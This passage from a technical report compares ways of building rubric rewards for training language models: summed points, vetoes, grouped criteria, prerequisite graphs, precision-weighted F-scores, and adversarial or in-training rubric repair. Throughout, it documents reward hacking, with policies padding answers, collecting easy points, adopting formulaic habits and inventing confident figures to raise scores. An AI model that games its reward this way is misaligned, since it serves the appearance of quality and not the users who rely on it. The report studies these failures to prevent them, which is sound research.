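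Training on a summed score leads a policy to make up for failures with easy points, because each criterion contributes its weight times the probability that the policy meets it. The policy therefore gains most where that probability is easiest to raise. Suppose training could raise the chance of giving storage advice from 10% to 90%, or the chance of naming the right cause from 50% to 70%. Storage advice, with a weight of 2, would add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points to the average score, while naming the cause, with a weight of 5, would add only 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example in which a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated may earn the same points, but a model can write the reminder without any clinical reasoning.

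### Heavier penalties

The simplest remedy is to keep the sum and raise the weights on faults. Ryu and colleagues tested this on medical rubrics in which absence-based criteria carry less than a tenth of the weight. They had a language model raise the weights of those criteria and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each set of weights. GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubric, then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's. The policy trained with the original weights won 3.1% of the comparisons, and the one trained with the heavier weights won 8.5%. Average answer length fell only slightly, from 9,195 characters to 9,106. On HealthBench prompts, the win rate fell slightly with the heavier weights, from 7.1% to 6.3%.

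Ryu and colleagues also tried adding two general criteria to every rubric. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, with nothing repeated, padded or tangential. The other required every claim to be correct and supported. The policy trained with these criteria won 4.3% of the comparisons, and 18.5% on HealthBench, and its answers still averaged 8,457 characters.

These changes may have done so little because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. An answer of 9,000 characters almost always contains a needless sentence, so all 16 answers in a group are likely to fail the necessity criterion, and its weight cancels out. A true-or-false verdict also gives no credit for cutting ten needless sentences to five.

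Raising the weights of important positive criteria didn't help either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a run that tripled the weights of criteria tagged as critical, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and set the weights of criteria on needless tests to −1. The policy scored 25.3 on the physician criteria not used in training, compared with 26.0 under the original weights.

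One added criterion worked better. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and its weight was between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of the rest of the rubric. The score on the physician criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The untrained model met this criterion in 46% of its answers, so many groups probably contained both answers that met it and answers that didn't. But the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria, so it partly trained the policy for the test. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the judge's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and rejected about half of those verdicts.

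### A veto

A veto cancels the credit that an answer has earned elsewhere if the answer commits a listed fault. Tian and colleagues use one in their rewards for questions about images. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, their rule can be written as

reward = V × [α × A + (1 − α) × C],

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, C is the weighted share of positive criteria that the answer meets, and α sets the balance between them. V is normally 1 but becomes 0 if the judge confirms any of the listed faults.

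In the bread rubric, a complete, plain answer with one false claim scores 10 − 4 = 6 when the points are summed, while an honest answer that gives only the cause scores 5. If a false claim triggers a veto, the first answer scores 0 regardless of its other points.

But a single mistake by the judge can also cancel all of an answer's points. Suppose four answers deserve 10, 8, 8 and 5 points, and the judge wrongly finds a false claim in the best one. The table shows the advantage that GRPO assigns to each answer.

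| Answer | Correct verdicts | Mistake costs 4 points | Mistake triggers a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (deserves 10) | +1.26 | −0.58 | −1.61 |
| 2 (deserves 8) | +0.14 | +0.96 | +0.84 |
| 3 (deserves 8) | +0.14 | +0.96 | +0.84 |
| 4 (deserves 5) | −1.54 | −1.35 | −0.08 |

With a four-point penalty, the judge's mistake does harm, but training still discourages the worst answer most. With a veto, the same mistake makes training discourage the best answer most and the worst one hardly at all. Each added veto also makes a mistake more likely. If the judge wrongly reports each fault in 5% of clean answers, and its mistakes are independent, five vetoes would reject about 23% of clean answers.

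A veto can also remove the learning signal early in training. If 95% of the policy's answers contain a listed fault, all 16 answers in a group score 0 about 44% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

A veto discourages guessing more when the answer has already earned more points. An answer with 5 points for temperature and storage advice would risk them all by naming an uncertain cause, so guessing raises its average score only if the cause is right more than half the time. An answer with no other points has nothing to lose, so any guess raises its average score. A vetoed attempt never scores below an empty reply, so a veto doesn't push a weak policy towards non-answers in the way that large deductions can.

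Tian and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the veto helped, because the comparisons vary how the policy receives credit for the rubric and don't isolate the veto. Across four measures of general and academic image understanding, their policy averaged 66.25 when they trained it only on whether the final answer was correct, and 67.74 when they added the rubric. Crediting each criterion separately, and only to the part of the answer that earned it, raised the average to 68.04.

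Vetoes are safest on faults that a program can check. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the documentation for a component of the training library OpenEnv, describes a "gate" that returns 0 when a score is below a threshold and otherwise passes the score through. In its example for code, one gate requires the code to compile and another requires it to pass at least half the tests. If the code passes both gates, the rubric adds 70% of the test score to 30% of the style score. Code with a perfect style score that passes one test in three would earn 0.53 without the gates, but with them it earns 0. Checking the gates first also saves money, because the program skips slower checks, such as calls to a judge model, once an answer has failed.

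### Groups of criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which applies the same idea to parts of an answer. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. For a medical emergency, these might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

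score = (total weight of the groups that hold) / (total weight of all groups).

Each penalty becomes a requirement to avoid the fault, and a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. The language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that includes the failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict on whether the answer satisfies it.

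Suppose the bread rubric has two groups. The first requires the cause, the fact about temperature and no false claims, and is worth 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 points. The second requires storage advice and no needless formatting, and is worth 2 + 3 = 5 points. The table compares this grouping with the sum and with a veto that applies only to false claims.

| Answer | Sum | Veto | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cause and temperature, plain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
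| B: all three facts, in bullets | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Cause only, plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Temperature and storage advice but no cause, plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| All three facts and a false claim, plain | 0.60 | 0 | 0.29 |

Grouping widens the gap between answer A and the answer without a cause from 0.30 to 0.42. But an answer that gives only the cause then scores zero, which is lower than the score for an answer that skips the cause. The rubric's author could fix this by putting the cause and the false-claim rule in their own group. So the choice of groups matters as much as the weights.

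Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from improving each criterion. Suppose it names the cause in 10% of its answers, gives the temperature in 90%, and meets these criteria independently. When the points are summed, an extra percentage point on temperature is worth 3/5 as much as one on the cause. When the criteria are grouped, it is worth only 1/9 as much, because giving the temperature earns nothing unless the answer also names the cause. The policy then gains most from improving the criterion it meets least often.

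### ProRubric's controls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares ProRubric with other ways of scoring the same medical prompts for a 4-billion-parameter policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded all the answers, and each figure for a trained policy is an average of three runs.

| Reward | Physician criteria | Rubric coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
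| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, four levels per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, one group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

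Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that summing them had lost, while shorter answers recovered 1.1. Most of ProRubric's gain therefore comes from how it combines the criteria. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, which may be noise because the runs varied by about that much. Partial credit within groups did as well as the strict rule, so requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem essential. None of the better methods has the judge score each criterion alone and add up the results.

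Strict groups lead to more tied rewards. When ProRubric put all the criteria into one group, 63% to 66% of the sets of eight answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards. If only 5% of answers passed, there would be about that many ties, because all eight answers would fail 66% of the time. The policy learns nothing from a tie, which may be why this version had lower rubric coverage. Three groups allow up to eight scores, and scoring each group on four levels allows more.

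ProRubric slows the policy's decline on the physician criteria, but the policy still ends up well below the untrained model. ProRubric adds up the groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by adding material for another. The trained policy's answers are three times as long as the untrained model's. In a repeat of the experiment scored on 300 prompts, training on the sum lowered the score from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while training with ProRubric lowered it to 50.3. By step 300, the score was 23.8 with the sum and 35.3 with ProRubric.

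Judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers to ProRubric's in 33% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 80%. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored answers on the physician criteria, the untrained model got 33.7, the word-for-word groups 22.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the sum 14.4. Both judges agree that grouping beats the sum, but they don't agree that ProRubric's rewriting adds anything in medicine.

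Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, scored 66.3 on the physician criteria, higher than any of these rewards. Its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The example answers came with the training rubrics, and each was the highest-scoring of six attempts under its rubric. Fine-tuning may have done better on the physician criteria because one round of selection exploits a rubric's gaps less than 300 rounds of training do, or because the example answers were good. On MedQA, a medical exam, however, the fine-tuned model scored 5.7 points lower than the untrained model, while ProRubric scored about the same as it.

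### Prerequisites between criteria

A softer alternative to grouping links only those criteria that depend on each other. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model draw a graph of these links for each rubric before training. If an answer fails a prerequisite, the criteria that depend on it keep only part of their credit. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the formula is

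credit = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ],

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, from 0 to 1, and q is the credit for the prerequisite. The constant λ is the share that survives when the prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak link, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the prerequisite holds. A criterion with several prerequisites has one bracketed factor for each.

If the temperature criterion depends strongly on the cause, an answer that gives the temperature and storage advice but no cause earns 3 × 0.2 + 2 = 2.6 points instead of 5. If the judge is undecided about the cause and scores it 0.5, the temperature criterion keeps 60% of its credit, whereas a hard gate would have to give it all or none.

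Lv and colleagues compared this soft method with a plain sum and with hard gates built from the same graph. With one 7-billion-parameter policy, the average score on three benchmarks of medical, writing and legal tasks was 66.4 for the sum, 64.0 for the hard gates and 72.6 for the soft method. They suggest that hard gates discard valid credit when the judge's verdicts are noisy. This is consistent with the gains from strict grouping, because ProRubric's judge gives one verdict on each group. The hard gates act on separate verdicts, so one wrong verdict can cancel several right ones.

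These scores come from rubrics, so overall quality may still have declined, as it did in other rubric-trained policies. People compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred the soft version to the sum in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but Lv and colleagues note that this measured how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct.

Writing the prerequisite into the criterion gives some of the benefit without a graph. For example, "states that staling is fastest at fridge temperature" becomes "names starch recrystallisation as the cause and states that it is fastest at fridge temperature". When Lv and colleagues rewrote criteria this way and still summed the points, the average over two policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph. However, the rewritten criteria are compound, and judges often give credit when a response meets only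 half of a compound criterion.

### Adding precision to coverage

Groups and prerequisites change how an answer earns points, but neither directly penalises unnecessary sentences. Ryu and colleagues address this with a reward called FORK, which combines rubric coverage with precision. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

Their credit method decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to rubric criteria. Each criterion splits one unit of credit equally among its matching sentences. The judge sets a threshold for each answer, and sentences with less credit than that don't count as necessary. If three sentences say that starch recrystallises, each gets a third of a unit, so with a threshold of 0.5 none of them counts. Repeating a point can therefore make the original sentence count as unnecessary too.

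The reward is an F-score, a kind of average that stays low if either measure is low:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage).

The two measures count equally when β = 1, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. The table applies the formula with β = 1 to the bread rubric's three positive criteria.

| Answer | Sentences | Necessary and correct | Coverage | Precision | F-score |
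|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cause and temperature | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All three facts | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three facts and one false sentence | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All three facts and seven needless sentences | 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Coverage alone gives the last three answers the same score. The F-score separates them. Removing any needless sentence raises the reward, so training has a signal even when every answer in a group is padded.

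An ordinary average of precision and recall is easier to game than the F-score. A single correct sentence that covers a tenth of the rubric has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its average is 0.55 but its F-score is 0.18. When Ryu and colleagues trained a policy with the ordinary average, its coverage was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for a policy trained with the F-score.

The next table compares FORK with other rewards for the same policy. GPT-5.4 graded all the answers. The win rates are against the untrained model, and the judge did not see the rubric when making those comparisons.

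| Reward | Win rate | Length in characters | Coverage | Precision | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 2,432 | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Coverage only | 3.1% | 9,195 | 35.7% | 25.5% | 7.1% |
| F-score, asking directly whether each sentence is necessary | 44.0% | 4,312 | 33.8% | 47.7% | 63.4% |
| Judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 3,584 | 27.5% | 47.5% | 71.6% |
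| FORK | 68.0% | 3,533 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 74.1% |

Training with FORK gave 3.2 points less coverage than training with the coverage reward, but the answers were less than half as long and won most of the comparisons that the coverage-trained model had lost. With β = 1.25, FORK matched the coverage reward's 35.8% coverage, and precision was still 49.0%. The FORK-trained model with β = 1.25 also met more absence-based criteria (42.9%) than the untrained model (40.4%), while the coverage-trained model met fewer (37.2%).

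The loss of coverage can be larger in other fields. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, a policy trained on science prompts with FORK covered 58.9% of the rubric, compared with 64.4% for one trained with the coverage reward. The FORK policy still had a higher win rate, at 67.1% compared with 16.1%.

The win rates depend on the judge's instructions. GPT-5.4 had the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their rubric-free judges, which favour the short, accurate answers that FORK trains for. With different instructions, FORK won 84.8% of the comparisons, but the simpler F-score, based on direct questions about each sentence, won 84.6%. The extra work of matching sentences to criteria may therefore matter less than the first comparison suggests. Both sets of comparisons used language models as judges, so human readers might judge the answers differently.

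FORK also depends on the judge correctly assessing whether each sentence is true, and it requires many more verdicts than scoring coverage alone. The untrained model's answers contained about 18 sentences each, so checking every sentence against a rubric with 25 criteria would require about 450 verdicts per answer, although the judge can give many of them in one call.

Precision also treats all errors alike. In a complete answer of 20 sentences, either a fatal drug dose or a needless remark lowers precision from 1 to 0.95 and the F-score to 0.97. A medical rubric would therefore need an extra rule for dangerous errors, such as a veto on wrong doses. Ryu and colleagues' comparisons don't include a reward that combines the F-score with such a veto.

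### One overall mark or separate marks

The medical controls support Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one overall mark trains better policies than a weighted sum. The policy trained on an overall mark from 1 to 10 scored 36.7 on the physician criteria, almost the same as the one trained with ProRubric. When the policy had 8 billion parameters, it scored 47.6 with the overall mark, 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the sum. An overall mark is also easier to set up, because nobody has to group or rewrite the criteria.

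The overall mark probably helps because the judge can lower it sharply when an answer misses the main decision, whatever else the answer contains. This requires the judge to recognise which criterion is decisive. In science, where the criteria describe steps in a derivation, the overall mark recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points that the sum had lost on a general test of appropriateness. ProRubric recovered 7.5, perhaps because its rewritten groups stated what a correct derivation had to achieve.

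An overall mark also doesn't stop answers from getting longer. The policy trained on it wrote about 10,700 characters, nearly as many as with the sum. The judge's instructions matter. For Ryu and colleagues' overall-preference reward, the judge was instructed to compare each answer with the untrained model's on coverage, necessity and factual correctness. The policy trained on that reward wrote only 3,584 characters and won 65.4% of its comparisons, but its coverage rose only from 22.6% to 27.5%. A three-way reward (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss) gives the same score to any two answers that beat the untrained model, even if one covers far more of the rubric.

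A developer who trains on an overall score can still track individual faults by having the judge mark each criterion separately on a sample of answers from each checkpoint. These marks show which faults are becoming more common, and the policy can't earn points from them because they aren't part of the reward.

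## Testing a rubric for missing penalties and revising it during training

No scoring rule can deduct points for a fault that the rubric doesn't describe. A developer can find some of these faults before training by writing bad answers on purpose and scoring them. Others appear only once the policy starts producing them, so the developer also has to look for new faults during training.

### Editing ordinary answers

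The easiest test uses answers that the untrained model has already written. The developer edits each answer to include one shortcut a model might take, scores both versions with the full rubric, and averages the difference. An edit that makes an answer worse should lower its score. If the average score rises, training will probably reinforce the change. If it stays the same, the rubric lacks a penalty for it.

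*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied six edits to answers on 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in reward, out of 100, under four scoring methods. In the second column, the scoring also includes the general criterion on scope and fit to the user.

| Edit | Sum of points | Sum, plus the scope criterion | ProRubric | One overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
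| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Meet part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.9 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 | −4.6 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

A change of about one point means little, as the paraphrase row shows. When the points are summed, adding a needless and risky test does not lower the score, because no criterion forbids it. With the scope criterion added, the same edit lowers the score by 4.6 points, and the gain from naming an item falls by more than half.

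The scope criterion didn't help with missing advice, though. The judge marked it unmet for 57.1% of the answers without their key sentence, close to the 54.0% for unedited answers, compared with 81.7% for answers with added rubric terms. Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under all four rewards. A rubric with this problem needs a positive criterion for the decision itself, with enough weight that other points can't easily make up for missing it.

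The gain from naming an item has a 95% interval of 5.9 to 8.7 points. With 30 answers instead of 300, the interval would be about three times as wide, which would still be narrow enough to detect a gain of 7 points but not a gain of 2.

The test is better at finding weaknesses than at predicting their effects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the test in three other fields and added an edit inserting correct, relevant material that no criterion requires. The last column gives the change after training on the sum, measured with four general criteria on focus, fit to the user, repetition and uncertainty.

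| Field | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Change in quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine had the largest gains from both edits and the largest decline. But the writing policy improved even though its rubrics also gave nearly 19 points for unrequested material. A developer should treat a suspicious result as a reason to inspect the rubric, not as a prediction that the policy will decline.

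### The same test on the bread rubric

Answer A explains the cause and the effect of temperature in plain prose and scores 8. The next table shows its score if the judge applies the bread rubric literally.

| Edit to answer A | Verdict that changes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | None | 0 |
| Delete the cause | Names starch recrystallisation | −5 |
| Add "Some people own bread bins" | Gives storage advice, if the judge is lenient | 0 or +2 |
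| Advise buying an expensive vacuum sealer | Gives storage advice | +2 |
| Put 300 words on the history of bread before the explanation | None | 0 |
| Make every point twice | None | 0 |

The rubric works well when a response omits the cause, because the criterion for the cause carries half of the positive points. It handles irrelevant material and repetition poorly, and its storage criterion rewards any storage advice, even if it is unsuitable.

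The storage criterion could become "recommends an ordinary way to store the loaf, such as a bread bin or the freezer; mentioning a container without advising its use does not count". A new penalty could deduct 2 points when the answer "contains a passage that neither explains why the loaf goes stale nor helps the user store it", and another could cover repetition. The developer then reruns the edits and rescores the original answers. Answers A and B should lose nothing under the new penalties. If they do, either the wording is too broad or the judge is misapplying it.

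These edits test only for faults that the developer has thought of. Even the clinical edits were designed to imitate what trained policies do. A developer can have a model search for unfamiliar faults.

### Answers written to earn full marks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an automatic search called RubricArmor, which works on one question's rubric at a time:

1. An attacker model reads the question and the rubric. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
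2. A judge marks the answer on each criterion. The attack continues only if the answer earns full marks.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is really there and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The new rubric has to give the bad answer a lower score, and a reviewing model checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

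The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only the city's name. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

The independent check in step 3 prevents the repair model from adding a requirement just because the attacker reported a fault. A valid alternative or a missing optional detail doesn't count as a fault.

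Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 73.97% for the best competing method. The number of criteria rose only slightly (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of sets), so most of the improvement came from changing criteria rather than adding them.

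Two reduced versions of the attack did worse than the full one. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.80% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. Asking a model what is missing from a rubric is therefore a poor substitute for making it write a bad answer that passes.

The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user questions and measured each in five ways, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.93% to 33.64%. The win rate was 31.89% with rubrics from the method in *Chasing the Tail*, the strongest competitor in the accuracy test. Without the adjustment, that method's rubrics were slightly ahead (39.99%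 to 39.64%), which suggests that the policy trained on them relied more on longer answers. Language models judged all the comparisons.

One step in the Rubricon pipeline also uses bad answers. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely its rubrics' rankings of answers matched those of expert-written rubrics, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the average over four benchmarks after each step.

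| Step | Agreement with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add missing requirements from the question | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add criteria from deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add criteria from answers meant to be complete | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

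The bad answers produced the largest gain of any step. Drawing on the other drafts and rereading the question together added four criteria but brought no improvement. Agreement is still modest, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

### Questions with no honest answer

A rubric can also reward a model for inventing an answer when it should say that none is available. ImpossibleRubrics tests for this with 169 questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. Some rest on a false premise or ask for a complete list that nobody could compile, and others cite sources that conflict.

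In tests by Qin and colleagues, stronger models generally wrote safer rubrics. On 150 questions, dishonest answers exploited 8% of the rubrics from Opus 5 and 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini. Telling the rubric-writing model to guard against such answers did not eliminate this difference.

They also selected 45 hard questions on which at least two of three reference models had written exploitable rubrics. On these, the best rubric writer's rate was 36%, and seven of the eleven did worse than a crude rubric that rewards decisive answers (64%). Rubrics based on the test's own certificates of honest and dishonest claims were never exploited. That result is partly guaranteed, because the same certificates determine which answers count as dishonest, but it does show that a rubric can be safe on these questions if its author knows exactly what the evidence allows.

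A developer can apply the idea to the bread rubric by asking, "Exactly how many hours longer will my loaf last outside the fridge?" This depends on the loaf, the kitchen and what the user means by stale. If a model-written rubric gives points for a single figure, a confident "31 hours" will score higher than an honest answer that explains this.

The developer also needs matching questions that can be answered; otherwise, a rubric that rewards every refusal would pass the test. Qin and colleagues include 48 such controls, 36 of which closely resemble the impossible questions. For example, one asks for "all" the members of a set that the evidence lists in full.

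### Writing penalties while the policy trains

All of these tests take place before the policy has been trained to raise its score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that looks for faults during training. Its main reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, not from a rubric, and the penalties correct habits that this model happens to reward.

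One cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores all 512.
2. Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups. Each has a label that shows whether it scored above or below its group's average.
3. The large model looks for flaws that the higher-scoring answers share, because the reward model already discourages the others. It describes a flaw in a sentence or two that a judge can check against a single answer, and it must find examples in at least two groups.
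4. Another call compares the proposal with the current penalties and discards it if one of them already covers the behaviour. Each round adds at most one penalty.
5. A smaller judge marks every new answer against all the current penalties in one pass. Each violation subtracts 0.5 from the reward model's score.
6. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any longer.

If the reward model scores an answer at 1.2 and the answer triggers two penalties of 0.5 each, it gets 1.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. Steps 2 to 4 run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

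Unlike standard GRPO, this training doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards, so a larger penalty has a stronger effect on the model's update. If a share f of the group commits the fault, the penalty lowers each offending answer's advantage by 0.5 × (1 − f) and raises each clean answer's by 0.5 × f. With 60% of the group at fault, the changes are −0.2 and +0.3. If every answer commits the fault, the penalty changes no advantages, which is a good reason to look for new habits every few steps, before they spread to the whole group.

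### What the penalties changed

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They then tested saved versions of the policy on separate benchmarks, MindEval (scored 1 to 6) for counselling and EQ-Bench (scored 0 to 100) for stories.

| Benchmark result | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
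|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best saved version | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best saved version | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

In the ordinary run without penalties, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Dynalize's late gains of 0.45 and 4.8 points are measured against that run at the same stage of training, and much of each gain comes from avoiding the fall. A developer could get 3.69 and 58.9 by stopping the ordinary run at its best point, and the best Dynalize versions score 0.23 and 3.2 points higher.

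The habits behind the fall were easy to recognise. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered the habit. Without penalties, almost all the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's private reasoning also changed, though the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum that was the source of the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

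The large model wrote 20 penalties for counselling, including ones for asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options and putting dashes between nearly every clause. These penalties affected the replies to a patient who said that irritation had taken over. The policy without penalties wrote several paragraphs with bold phrases and three bulleted exercises, while the Dynalize policy asked in a few sentences what the irritation had looked like.

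About half of the counselling gain comes from one of MindEval's five scores, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic (3.66 against 2.52). The gains on the other four are about 0.19 to 0.34. The instructions for writing penalties list formulaic openings and templated structure as typical flaws, so the method targeted much of what that score measures. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged the benchmark, but two other judges found gains at least as large. Each result comes from a single training run per method, and no clinicians or readers compared the answers.

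The penalties have some of the faults that this report has described in rubrics. Despite the check for duplicates, at least five of the 20 counselling penalties are for explaining why a technique or symptom matters when the patient hasn't asked. When several of them are on the list together, one explanation can lose 0.5 points for each. The penalty for opening with "Okay" applies to every reply that does so, although the real fault is that most replies open that way. Penalties can also be removed too early. In the story run, a penalty on excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and had to be added again at step 45.

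Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating the habits they had discovered to its 30,000 training examples, then used it to train a new policy. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the new policy's habits were different from the earlier ones. Training on conversations of up to four replies didn't prevent the fall either.

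Nobody has reported using Dynalize with a rubric, but the procedure would also apply to one. The large model would read the rubric's highest-scoring answers and look for flaws that no criterion mentions. The developer would have to change the deduction of 0.5, which is half the range when rubric scores run from 0 to 1.

### Adding, updating and omitting criteria

Other methods change the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), as Yang and colleagues summarise it, compares the policy's current answers with reference answers and draws new criteria from the differences. Zhang and colleagues' refinement, which contrasts strong answers, is similar but takes place before training. If the policy begins to open every answer about bread with a history of baking and the reference answer doesn't, the comparison can produce a criterion against this. The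 comparison can't reveal a fault that both answers share, and it may turn a harmless difference into a requirement.

The research system DR Tulu adds new information to its rubrics as training goes on, which helps when a rubric is missing facts. These updates alone don't discourage padding or flattery, since an answer can state every new fact and still ramble. EvoRubrics goes further and trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy at every training step.

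*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies between steps. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on one fixed set of easy points, but it can't add a penalty the rubric lacks. If the points are added up and every criterion has the same chance of being kept, the average reward is proportional to the reward from the full rubric, so padding that raises an answer's score under the full rubric still raises it on average. When a penalty is left out, answers with that fault lose no points for it at that step. A developer could keep all the penalties and drop only positive criteria, though that would raise the penalties' share of the score.

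| Method | What prompts a change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor (before training) | A bad answer that earns full marks | Faults that the attacker doesn't think of |
| Dynalize | A flaw common in high-scoring answers | Faults that have not appeared yet |
| Online rubric elicitation | A difference from a reference answer | Faults that the reference shares |
| DR Tulu | New information | Faults of style, length and emphasis |
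| Rubric Dropout | Chance | Any fault the full rubric omits |

RubricArmor and Dynalize complement each other. Yang and colleagues object that rubrics revised during training respond only to what the policy has already done, a limit that Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. Repairing the rubric beforehand deals with the predictable faults and leaves fewer to catch during training.

### What to watch and when to stop

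Developers can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, particularly if the penalties change. If a new three-point penalty applies to 60% of the current answers, the average reward drops by 1.8 points even though the answers are the same. Removing the penalty raises the average again. Developers therefore need to measure progress with a test that stays fixed.

Length is the easiest signal to track, because a program can record it at every step. A steady rise is a reason to read some answers, though it may turn out to be harmless. A length limit in the reward may not prevent it. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deducted up to half a point from answers longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the average answer from the policy trained on the sum grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. At a typical four characters per token, that is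 under 3,000 tokens, so the average answer never became long enough for the deduction to apply.

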